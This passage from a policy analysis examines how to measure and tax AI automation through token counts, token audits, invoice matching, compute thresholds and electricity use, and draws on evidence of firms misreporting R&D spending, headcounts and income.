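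Prices do not solve the problem, because they differ widely between models and change as new models replace old ones. In 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, $600 for the more powerful o1-pro, and $40 for o3, the successor to o1. Google charged $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claims company's $600,000 would have bought 1 billion output tokens from o1-pro or 40 billion from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A statistician who compared the company's token counts from one year to the next would learn little without knowing which models it had used.

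### Hidden reasoning tokens

The prices above include tokens that customers never see. Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The provider bills for these reasoning tokens but usually returns only the answer and perhaps a summary. Providers have legitimate reasons to hide the rest, since the steps are long and untidy and competitors could use them to copy the model.

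Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that four OpenAI models produced between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of the answer, so customers could see less than 4% of the output they paid for.

If those ratios held for claims work, the claims company would use about 13,200 tokens to produce a 500-token letter with o3 and about 23,700 with o3-mini. The customer would receive a similar letter either way. Claims letters may need less reasoning than the problems researchers use to test models, so the real ratios could be lower. But a tax per token would still depend heavily on how much reasoning the model did, which the company does not choose directly and cannot check.

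Customers therefore have to trust the provider's count. Sun and colleagues argue that providers have a motive to overcount and customers have no means of noticing, though they do not accuse any provider of overcharging. If tokens were taxed, the tax office would also rely on this count, and its risk would be that providers report too few tokens.

### Three stages of audit

Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company whose machines run the model check the provider's figures. Cloud companies already record how much computing power customers use and whether they use it to train a model or run one. The law would also require them to log tokens and report the tax due to the government. If one check failed, another would follow.

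In the first stage, the cloud company would check the provider's reported token count without seeing how the model works. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so Irwin and colleagues suggest research on marks embedded in the output that could verify the count, and on secure hardware that could confirm it as the model runs.

If the outside check failed, the government would use a standard rate for that type of model. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil companies, which relies on official prices because companies might report misleading ones. If the average request to a model uses 5,000 tokens, a provider that reported 3,000 per request and couldn't prove it would pay tax on 5,000.

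The standard would have to be reasonably accurate. Sun and colleagues predicted the length of a model's reasoning on mathematical, coding, medical and general questions, and came within 25% of the true length only 20% to 29% of the time. That would be too inaccurate for a single request, but a tax office would apply the standard to millions of requests, and many of the errors would cancel out.

Systematic errors would remain. A provider whose customers mostly send long insurance files would use more tokens per request than average. It would therefore pay less under the standard rate than under an accurate count, and would have little reason to make its own figures easy to verify. A commission would also have to revise the averages whenever a new model came out.

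In the last stage, the law would require the provider to show independent auditors how its model produced the tokens. Irwin and colleagues intend this as a last resort because it exposes trade secrets, but they concede that it is the only stage that would work today.

The plan also depends on the cloud company being independent of the AI provider. Google runs its Gemini models on its own machines, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that fills both roles, but the government would then have to rely on one firm for both figures.

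### What a token audit can detect

Researchers have built early versions of the outside check, including one described in *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The provider creates a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token and commits to the whole set in advance. An independent auditor then draws a sample, checks that it belongs to the committed set, and tests whether the hidden reasoning is relevant to the answer. The auditor sees less than 4% of the hidden tokens themselves.

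CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts. It reached that rate when the provider had added three false tokens for every real one, which would quadruple the hidden part of the bill. When only 10% of the tokens were false, CoIn caught 40.1% of cases. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains less from small exaggerations, but 10% of a large provider's revenue would still be a lot of money.

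Repeated audits make inflation easier to catch. If the 40.1% chance of detection applied independently to each answer, checking five answers would catch a provider that inflated all of them at least once in 92% of cases. However, CoIn can also wrongly flag honest providers. One of its two relevance checks rejected about 12% of genuine samples, although the full audit combines several checks before it reaches a verdict. If the audit wrongly flagged honest answers 10% of the time, again independently, five audits would flag an honest provider at least once in 41% of cases. A regulator would have to look at how often a provider failed over many audits and not treat one failure as proof.

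CoIn is less suited to collecting tax because it needs the provider's cooperation and an audit begins when a customer suspects an overcharge. A customer has no reason to complain if a provider underreports its token sales to the government, and CoIn's tests covered only counts that were too high.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that dishonest providers can mislead current token audits, including CoIn, because the audited provider supplies the evidence. A better check would use records held by someone else.

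### Matching the customer's invoice with the tax return

The government could check a provider's reports against its customers' invoices. In Irwin and colleagues' account, a dishonest provider would overcharge its customers and report too few tokens to the government, so the two sets of figures would differ. Irwin and colleagues do not propose this comparison, but it resembles the way countries enforce value added tax.

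Under value added tax, each business charges tax on what it sells and reclaims the tax it paid on what it bought. It needs its suppliers' invoices to reclaim that tax, so a supplier that leaves a sale out of its own return risks a mismatch with its customer's claim.

Suppose the AI service on route 1 processes 50 billion tokens a year for the claims company at $10 per million, and the tax is 50 cents per million. An honest provider would bill $500,000 and pay $25,000 in tax. A dishonest one might bill for 60 billion tokens and report 40 billion to the tax office, collecting $600,000 and paying $20,000 in tax. The claims company cannot see the hidden tokens, and the tax office sees only the return, but they would find a gap of 20 billion tokens if they compared the bill with the return.

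If the provider knew that the tax office would compare the figures, it would have to give both parties the same number. The table shows the provider's outcome for each choice.

| Tokens reported to both | Customer pays | Tax | Left for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | $400,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 |
| 50 billion (the true count) | $500,000 | $25,000 | $475,000 |
| 60 billion | $600,000 | $30,000 | $570,000 |

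Understating token counts would lose the provider $95,000, because each token earns far more as a sale than it costs in tax. Matching should therefore protect the tax office well. It would not protect the customer, because overstating would still gain the provider $95,000. The government would also collect an extra $5,000 from the fraud. Customers would need an audit like CoIn, or the option of moving to a cheaper provider.

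The tax office could check a random sample of customers instead of every invoice. If a provider had understated its sales to 5% of its customers, a sample of 60 would include at least one of the affected customers about 95% of the time. Before relying on this method, a government could try it with one large provider to see how many mismatches came from fraud and how many from ordinary differences in billing dates and refunds.

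Customers would need a reason to submit accurate invoices. Under value added tax, they do so to get a refund. In the United States, the reason could be the deduction for business expenses, which would save the claims company $126,000 on a $600,000 bill at the 21% rate. The tax office could require the company to submit an invoice stating the number of tokens before allowing the deduction. A customer and provider could still agree to describe part of the charge as consulting, because the customer could deduct that too.

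This method would not work for the tax Irwin and colleagues propose, because that tax would fall only on consumers, who do not file invoices or deduct what they spend on chatbots. Value added tax has the same weakness at the final sale.

It would also add little to H.R. 10044. For ordinary sales, the tax office could check the provider's revenue by matching dollar amounts, without counting tokens. The token count would matter mainly for free or flat-rate services, whose customers aren't billed per token.

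Matching could be more useful for finding automation outside the firm. Suppose the law required each business to state on its invoices how many AI tokens went into the service, much as value added tax passes along a chain of suppliers. The contractor on route 3 would report to the claims company how many tokens it bought from a provider, and the contractor on route 4, which employs people, would report none. The claims company and the government could then tell apart two contracts that look the same in the company's accounts.

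A contractor's token count would not show whether its AI decided claims or only helped its staff. A contractor with many clients would also have to divide its tokens among them, and it could assign more to clients that didn't object. The government could check the contractor's total against the provider's sales, but only if the provider or the contractor filed returns in the same country. A contractor that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have no provider's invoice to pass on.

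## Whether computing power can stand in for AI use

A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gets no invoice from an AI provider, but it still needs chips, because every AI model works by carrying out a very large number of simple calculations. Some regulators therefore measure computing power, which the industry calls compute. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

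Chips are easier to regulate than software because they are physical objects. The most advanced ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them. A large data centre also needs land, cooling and a connection to the power grid. Irwin and colleagues note that a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips. This gives those countries' governments legal authority over the chips.

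The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their production. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use under half of the world's AI computing power. Rules that applied only to those developers would not cover the rest of that computing power.

### Thresholds for training a model

Most existing rules count training compute. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a safety law for large AI developers, uses the same threshold alongside a revenue test.

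The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose this risk.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as an initial filter. Regulators would use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to determine what precautions each one needs. The paper calls compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

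Training compute is a worse proxy for automation, because the developer finishes training before any customer uses the model. The claims company trains no model on route 1, and on route 2 its engineers adapt someone else's model, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The company could automate all 100 of its jobs without coming near either threshold.

### How a developer estimates its total

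A developer that knows its hardware can calculate:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 35% of that speed, the total is about 9.1 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If they average 40%, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25, just over it. The developer can look up the right percentage in its logs, but an outsider who knows only the number of chips has to guess.

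The other method starts from the model's design:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × tokens of training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which agrees with the lower hardware figure.

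The result also depends on which work the developer includes. The EU total covers the main training run, fine-tuning and the creation of artificial training data. If the last two added 20% to the total for the model in the example, it would rise to 1.08 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

### Better methods need fewer operations

Critics doubted early on that a fixed number of operations would remain a meaningful threshold. Hooker (2024) questioned whether a model's risks change at any particular level of compute in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

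The strongest recent evidence against the thresholds comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same. Public estimates had usually been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong, the company's count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

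The 2023 order would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. If experts have been overestimating one of the best-known AI companies, regulators also can't rely on outside estimates to catch a developer that fails to report.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast training methods improve. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10^26 operations today, an equally capable one will take:

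10^26 ÷ (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

operations in two years' time. A model that is now exactly at the old US threshold would by then be well below the EU's.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the calculation combines a trend in model capabilities with data on how much compute developers used. Overstating every model's compute by the same proportion would not change the estimated rate, but if the data overstated compute more for recent models, efficiency has been improving faster than sixfold a year.

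Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53 but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would combine the lower threshold with a test of AI revenue or research spending.

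At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress. A regulator could instead divide the threshold by six every year. The EU's threshold would then fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 operations after two years. If a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent and achieves 35% of that speed, a training run of that size costs about $440,000. Many universities and small firms could afford one, so the regulator would have far more models to examine.

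Some developers have proposed measuring the model instead of the computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. However, Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and favours combining tests of finished models with other checks.

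### From building models to running them

Training a single model also uses only a small part of a large developer's compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price above, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, so that quarter's spending would pay for about 60 of them. The rest of the compute goes to experiments, failed attempts and serving customers, which a per-model threshold would not record.

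In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute. It released a snapshot of its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Published figures would help the public see how much computing power a developer puts into building new models, but publication is voluntary, and the figures do not break down use by customer.

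Inference compute is closer to deployment intensity, or how much a firm or a whole market uses AI. On route 1, the claims company buys 60 billion tokens a year if its provider charges $10 per million. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^22 operations a year, about 1/830 of the EU's training threshold. If the chips running the model average 10% of their peak speed, four of them could do the work 40 people used to do.

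Cloud companies could take such figures from the usage records they already keep. Training and inference are usually easy to tell apart, because a training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks, while inference uses smaller groups of chips and varies with demand.

A cloud company's records name only its direct customer, however:

| Route | Where the model runs | What a cloud company's records would show |
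|---|---|---|
| 1. AI service | The AI provider's data centre, or a cloud it rents | The AI provider's total |
| 2. Own system, rented chips | A cloud company's data centre | The claims company renting four chips |
| 2. Own system, own chips | The claims company's office | Nothing |
| 3. Contractor with AI | The contractor's provider, or its own machines | The provider or contractor, if either rents chips |
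| 4. Contractor abroad | No model | Nothing about AI |

The cloud company's records are most useful when the claims company builds its own system on rented chips, because no AI provider bills it for the tokens. Renting four chips year-round at $2 an hour each costs about $70,000. A government that received the cloud company's list of customers could ask the claims company what it was running.

### A US rule that attributes computing power to customers

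The closest thing to such a list in current law comes from export controls. For years the United States restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but not the renting of chips elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register partly closed this gap by requiring buyers of certain chips in China to check who was using them remotely and keep out unauthorised users.

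A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

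"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the limit. Running for a year at 35% of peak speed, they could do roughly 8 × 10^24 operations, not far below the EU's training threshold.

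In practice a data centre operator has to know where its customers and their parent companies are based and add up the capacity it gives them. The total must include other sites that share work with its own over a network. The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive, so an operator that takes on a new Chinese customer may need a licence for chips it already has. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

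A tax office could borrow this system's method of adding up computing power by parent company, which would stop a group from staying under a threshold by spreading its use across subsidiaries. But the rule counts the capacity a customer can access, so 760 idle chips count as much as 760 busy ones. The claims company's four chips would have about half a percent of the TPP that triggers the rule. A threshold low enough to include the company would also cover a huge number of ordinary cloud customers, many of whom use such chips for film effects or scientific modelling.

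### Electricity as a meter

Electricity is simpler to measure than operations because utilities already meter it. In August 2026, Rep. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 10102 to tax data centres' electricity use. Leddy reports that data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity would pay one cent per kilowatt-hour. A site drawing just over 1 megawatt all year would use just over 8.76 million kilowatt-hours and pay just over $87,600. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The money could go towards housing, infrastructure, public lands and cleaning up hazardous waste.

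Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress by approving what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen.

The federal tax would be tiny in the claims company's case. If each of the four chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, together they use about 52,600 kilowatt-hours a year. On route 1 the provider would owe $526 for them, compared with the $183,600 in payroll tax that the government lost. On route 2 the company would owe nothing for chips in its own office, because the site would draw far less than 1 megawatt.

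Faivre and Cen point out that electricity used for AI is hard to separate from other use. A search engine's results can generate data that later trains a model, and it is unclear whether the electricity used to produce those results counts as AI use. A data centre that runs AI may also store email and stream video. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would identify AI data centres by their dense power supply or liquid cooling, but weather forecasters and film studios can use the same equipment.

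Even in a data centre that ran only AI, electricity use would be a poor measure of how much AI its customers used. If new chips did twice as many calculations per kilowatt-hour, the tax on the claims company's work would fall to $263 a year, although the same 40 jobs would be gone. Cooling also uses electricity, so identical chips could produce different bills in hot and cold climates.

Taxing electricity makes more sense as a response to the harm that power use itself causes. Data centres can raise bills for nearby households, partly because utilities build capacity for demand that may never arrive. Ohio's regulator responded by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they contract for, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Faivre and Cen note that taxing reserved capacity rewards steady demand, while taxing consumption rewards efficiency. That choice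 matters to a government concerned about the grid, but neither figure shows how AI affects jobs.

A tax on computing power would also fall on the wrong companies if the aim is to tax automation. Ramzanali lists 34 taxes, of which ten apply to data centres and two to chips. Data centre operators, cloud providers, investors and chip traders would pay those twelve. Only the four he classes as automation taxes would fall on employers. A data centre may pass its electricity tax on to customers, but it would spread the cost across all of them, including firms that use AI to help their staff and firms that use no AI.

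### Taxing operations or taxing tokens

A government could count computing operations and tax them directly. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax but call this one of the most serious alternatives. They concede that operations may be easier to audit than tokens.

They object that the number of computing operations is an unstable measure of the work that AI replaces. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. The provider then improves the model so that it produces the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations. A tax on operations would halve even though the website is worth just as much, while a tax on tokens would stay the same.

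The example holds the number of tokens fixed, but providers often change it. A newer model may produce far more hidden reasoning before it answers, and each extra token adds operations. The table applies both taxes to the claims company. The token tax is 50 cents per million tokens and the operations tax is $2.50 per 10^18 operations, so that both taxes start at $30,000.

| What the AI provider changes | Tokens a year | Operations a year | Token tax | Operations tax |
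|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Each token takes half the operations | 60 billion | 0.6 × 10^22 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| The model uses twice as many tokens per claim | 120 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | 120 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The company processes the same claims and has cut the same 40 jobs in every row. A token tax changes less than an operations tax when models become more efficient, but both taxes change when models reason for longer. The two changes can also offset each other in the operations tax, which would stay at $30,000 while the token tax doubled.

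The two taxes would also collect money in different places. An operations tax would apply where the chips are, so a country without data centres would collect nothing, and providers could move the work to a country with a lower rate. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer is billed. But an operations tax could cover training and research, for which developers sell no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a government could audit the operations part more easily and use the token part to reach foreign data centres. Providers would then have to report both quantities, and tokens, which track the customer's use, would still be harder to verify.

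### Firms that run their own models

Both taxes need someone to count what is taxed, which is difficult when the claims company runs an open-weight model on its own chips. H.R. 10044 would tax some such firms but leave them to count their own tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose research into monitoring the hardware instead.

The plan includes an international register of advanced chips, an idea from earlier work on regulating compute. Chip makers could report each sale and owners each transfer, much as with a robot register. The register would show that the claims company owned four chips, but only if it included almost every advanced chip sold. A register that started at the scale of the November 2026 rule would leave the company out.

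Knowing how many chips a firm owns also reveals little about how it uses them. An insurance business might use the same four chips to model flood damage, or leave them idle for most of the year. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest using trusted execution environments, secure areas in a chip that can provide evidence of which program ran. In principle, these could confirm that the claims company ran a particular model and how many tokens it processed. Irwin and colleagues list this as a question for research, along with how to protect confidential data and avoid slowing the chips down.

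Smaller models would make the problem worse. If the company could decide claims with a model of 10 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, it would need a tenth of the operations, less than one chip's worth. It might then run the model on ordinary office computers, which a register of advanced chips would not cover.

If secure chips worked as intended, the tax office could learn from them that the company had processed 60 billion tokens on route 2, as it could from the provider's bill on route 1. It would still have to find out whether the program had decided the claims or helped a handler decide them, because no count of chips, operations or kilowatt-hours shows which.

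## How firms respond when a measured quantity costs them money

No government has taxed automation long enough to show how firms would game the tax. Firms responded to South Korea's smaller tax credit by buying fewer robots, but they had no reason to hide the robots they did buy. The best evidence on gaming comes from rules about other quantities, such as research spending, the number of employees, and income. The firm or person who pays often reports these quantities, as with most measures of automation.

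### Relabelling ordinary costs as research

China taxes a company's profit at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, it spends enough on research and development (R&D). A 2008 reform set the required R&D spending at 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. Economists call such a threshold a notch because crossing it changes the tax rate on all of a company's profit.

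Suppose a medium-sized company has sales of 100 million yuan, profit of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million. It needs another 500,000 yuan of research to reach 4% of sales. If it moves 500,000 yuan of office costs into its research account, its tax falls from 2.5 million yuan to 1.5 million, even though it has done no more research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used companies' tax records to study the reform in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Reported research rose significantly, and they estimate that 24.2% of the increase was relabelling. Chinese accounts include research in administrative costs, so a firm that relabels other administrative costs as research reduces those other costs but leaves the total unchanged. The other costs dropped suddenly at firms that had just reached the threshold.

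In their simulations, a notch gives better value than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. A credit rewards relabelling by every firm that claims the credit, while a notch gives nothing to firms too far below the threshold to reach it. By the same logic, an automation threshold would mainly tempt firms near it to relabel, while a tax on each unit of automation would tempt all firms.

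The Chinese firms wanted to report a larger figure, whereas a firm facing an automation tax would want to report a smaller one. Underreporting may be easier, because a firm that claims a tax break draws attention to the costs it claims, while a cost it leaves out may go unnoticed.

### What random audits found in Britain

Britain also gives tax relief for research, and its experience shows how much gaming can go unnoticed. The tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of the relief in 2020–21, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *HMRC estimates error and fraud accounts for over £1bn of R&D claims*. After HMRC began investigating a random sample of claims, its estimate for the same year rose from £336 million to £1.13 billion, or 16.7% of the relief, as the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) reported.

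The rate of error and fraud was 17.6% the next year, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). It was 25.8% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 4.6% in the scheme that large companies mostly used. About half of the smaller companies' claims broke the rules at least in part, and 30% were entirely invalid.

These figures include honest mistakes, so they overstate gaming. The blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026) quotes HMRC as saying that investigators found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims they examined for 2020–21. Advisers also contributed to invalid claims. In an HMRC example, an agent persuades a small restaurant to claim relief for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the agent £1,600, then has to repay the full £4,000 with interest a year later. An automation tax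 would probably create similar work for advisers, who would look for systems that a firm could leave out of its return.

HMRC responded by increasing its research compliance staff from about 100 to over 500 and requiring companies to describe their projects. It checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, and the average check took 246 days. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The value of claims fell most in the arts and hospitality, where HMRC would not expect much research.

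Error and fraud in research tax relief fell to 9.9% in 2022–23 and 6.4% in 2023–24, according to the auditor's report in HMRC's 2025–26 accounts, although the second figure could be between 3.8% and 11.1%. The provisional rate for 2025–26 is 5.3%. In the latest completed random sample, 109 of the 334 claims from smaller companies still included spending that did not qualify. Closer checks helped, but a tax office would need a similar effort for automation, without the kind of legal definition that officials have applied to research for years.

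### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council to represent staff and sharing profits with them. Many more firms report 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns. Economists call this crowding on one side of a threshold "bunching".

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced welfare by 3.4% of GDP, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Such estimates treat the figures on tax returns as the firms' true size, so they attribute the crowding at 49 employees to firms that chose not to grow.

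Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the workforce sizes that firms had declared on their tax returns. They used the payroll records that employers send to the social security system for each worker, and applied the same definition of firm size as the tax return. In the recalculated data, the spike in the number of firms with 49 employees disappeared. Many firms that declared 49 employees had 50 or more.

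The pattern suggests that many firms underreported on purpose, though some may have miscounted. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Omitting one employee became much more common at firms with 50, omitting two at firms with 51, and so on, in each case bringing the declared total to exactly 49.

The false figure also affected which firms met their legal duties. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size did. The law bases this duty on the number of full-time equivalent workers, which is hard to calculate and not public. A union looking for firms that should have a council could usually see only the declared figure.

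An employer took little risk by misreporting its size on its tax return, because its tax did not directly depend on that number. Payroll records were harder to falsify because certified software produces them, employers can be fined for each wrong or missing line, and workers' pensions depend on them.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) argue in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that size-dependent regulations may cost less than earlier studies found. Firms that under-reported their size grew about as fast as similar firms that did not. Some firms may still have stayed small to avoid the rules, but the payroll data show little sign of it.

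An automation threshold could lead firms to misreport their numbers or to change their conduct, especially if crossing it were expensive. A government can correct a false headcount by using a better record, but a better record won't reverse a real change in conduct. Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to give half of its stock to a public fund. A company with $195 million would have a strong reason to turn customers away or to bill some of its AI work as consulting.

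### Income that someone else also reports

The French tax returns and payroll records counted the same workers, but only the payroll records had outside checks. Field experiments in Denmark and Chile show how much such checks matter.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers with the country's tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of them. Taxpayers had hidden well under 1% of the income that an employer, a bank or another third party had reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Auditors cannot trace every cash payment, so the true gap may be wider.

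The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, because people had little room to cheat on it.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) reports two experiments among more than 400,000 firms in Chile. In one, the tax authority sent firms letters announcing closer monitoring. The letters had less effect on reported sales to other businesses than on reported sales to consumers. Businesses keep invoices to reclaim value added tax, while consumers have no such reason to keep receipts. In the other, the authority told some firms that it would audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax, presumably because an audit could uncover sales the suppliers had not reported.

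An AI provider's sales to businesses are like the Chilean sales that left an invoice, and its consumer subscriptions are like the sales that did not. A firm's statement about why it cut jobs is more like the Danish income that only the taxpayer reported, which may help explain why employers left New York's automation box blank.

An employer's report confirms the exact sum on which a worker owes tax, but an AI provider can confirm only what its customer bought, not whether any of it replaced people.

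### Four tests for a measure

These cases suggest three questions about any measure of automation, and the way AI changes adds a fourth:

- **Who creates the record?** A firm can more easily shape a figure that it produces itself.
- **Does someone with an opposing interest also hold the record?** A copy helps most when its holder would lose from a false figure.
- **Is there a cheap substitute outside the definition?** If so, firms can avoid the rule legally.
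- **Does the quantity change when technology improves?** If it does, a firm's tax can change while the same jobs stay automated.

The table applies these tests to seven measures, assuming that each one costs the firm money.

| Measure | Who creates the record? | Does someone with an opposing interest hold it? | Cheap substitute outside the definition? | Change when technology improves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
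| Robot count | The robots' owner | Partly: suppliers have sales records but lose nothing if the owner omits a robot | Yes: dedicated machines, or an arm without its own controller | Falls if fewer, faster robots do the work |
| Capitalized software | The firm | Rarely: auditors and lenders worry more about assets recorded too high than too low | Yes: rented AI, which leaves no asset | Falls if coding agents make software cheaper to write |
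| Labour share | The firm | Partly: workers have an interest in correct payroll, but few outsiders can check value added | For company groups: paying a sister company more | Falls slightly as a cheaper AI bill raises value added |
| Employer reports | The employer | Partly: workers know that jobs have gone, but not always why | Yes: not replacing leavers, if only layoffs count | Little, because the reports count people |
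| Tokens | The AI provider | Yes for business customers with invoices, no for most consumers | Sometimes: an open-weight model on the firm's own chips | Rises or falls with the model's hidden reasoning |
| AI sales revenue | The AI provider | Yes for business customers, no for most consumers | Sometimes: an open-weight model, or AI sold as part of a service | Falls as AI gets cheaper |
| Compute | The cloud company, or the owner of the chips | Yes if the firm rents chips, no if it owns them | Yes: a smaller model, or a data centre abroad | Falls with efficiency, rises with longer reasoning |

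Only two of the seven rows have direct evidence, and it is thin. South Korea's credit shows that firms buy fewer robots when robots cost more after tax, but not whether firms would hide robots. New York's notices suggest under-reporting but cannot prove it. Research tax relief in China and Britain supports the entry on capitalized software only by analogy, as the French payroll data do for the payroll half of the labour share. The entries on tokens and AI revenue rely on the Chilean invoices. The entries on compute rely on reasoning about how cloud companies bill, since no government has taxed computing operations long enough to provide evidence.

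Tokens and AI revenue do well on the first two tests because an outside company keeps the count and its invoices to business customers show the amount. How much this helps depends on the price of a substitute. On route 1 the claims company pays its AI provider $600,000. On route 2 it pays its own engineers the same amount and also pays $45,900 in payroll tax. If the provider passed on all of an AI sales tax, switching to route 2 would save the company money only at tax rates above 7.65%. If route 2 also required renting four chips for about $70,000, the rate would have to exceed 19%.

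The 3% starting rate in H.R. 10044, Casar's token tax bill, is well below both figures. Weinberg's 10% surcharge and Chicago's 15% lease tax fall between them, so whether the company switched would depend on the cost of chips. Faivre and Cen expect such switching, but they doubt that a firm for which AI is only a tool would build its own system to avoid a low tax. They suggest adding a tax on data centres to cover firms that do. That tax would probably not cover the chips in the claims company's own office.

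Firms can manipulate the labour share more easily through prices than through payroll. Suppose the claims company belongs to a group and buys the $600,000 AI service from a sister company for $2 million. Its value added falls from $9.4 million to $8 million, so its labour share rises from 38.3% to 45%. In the earlier example, the government charges 15.3% of the amount by which payroll falls short of 60% of value added. The company's tax would therefore fall from $312,120 to $183,600, even though its payroll records were all correct.

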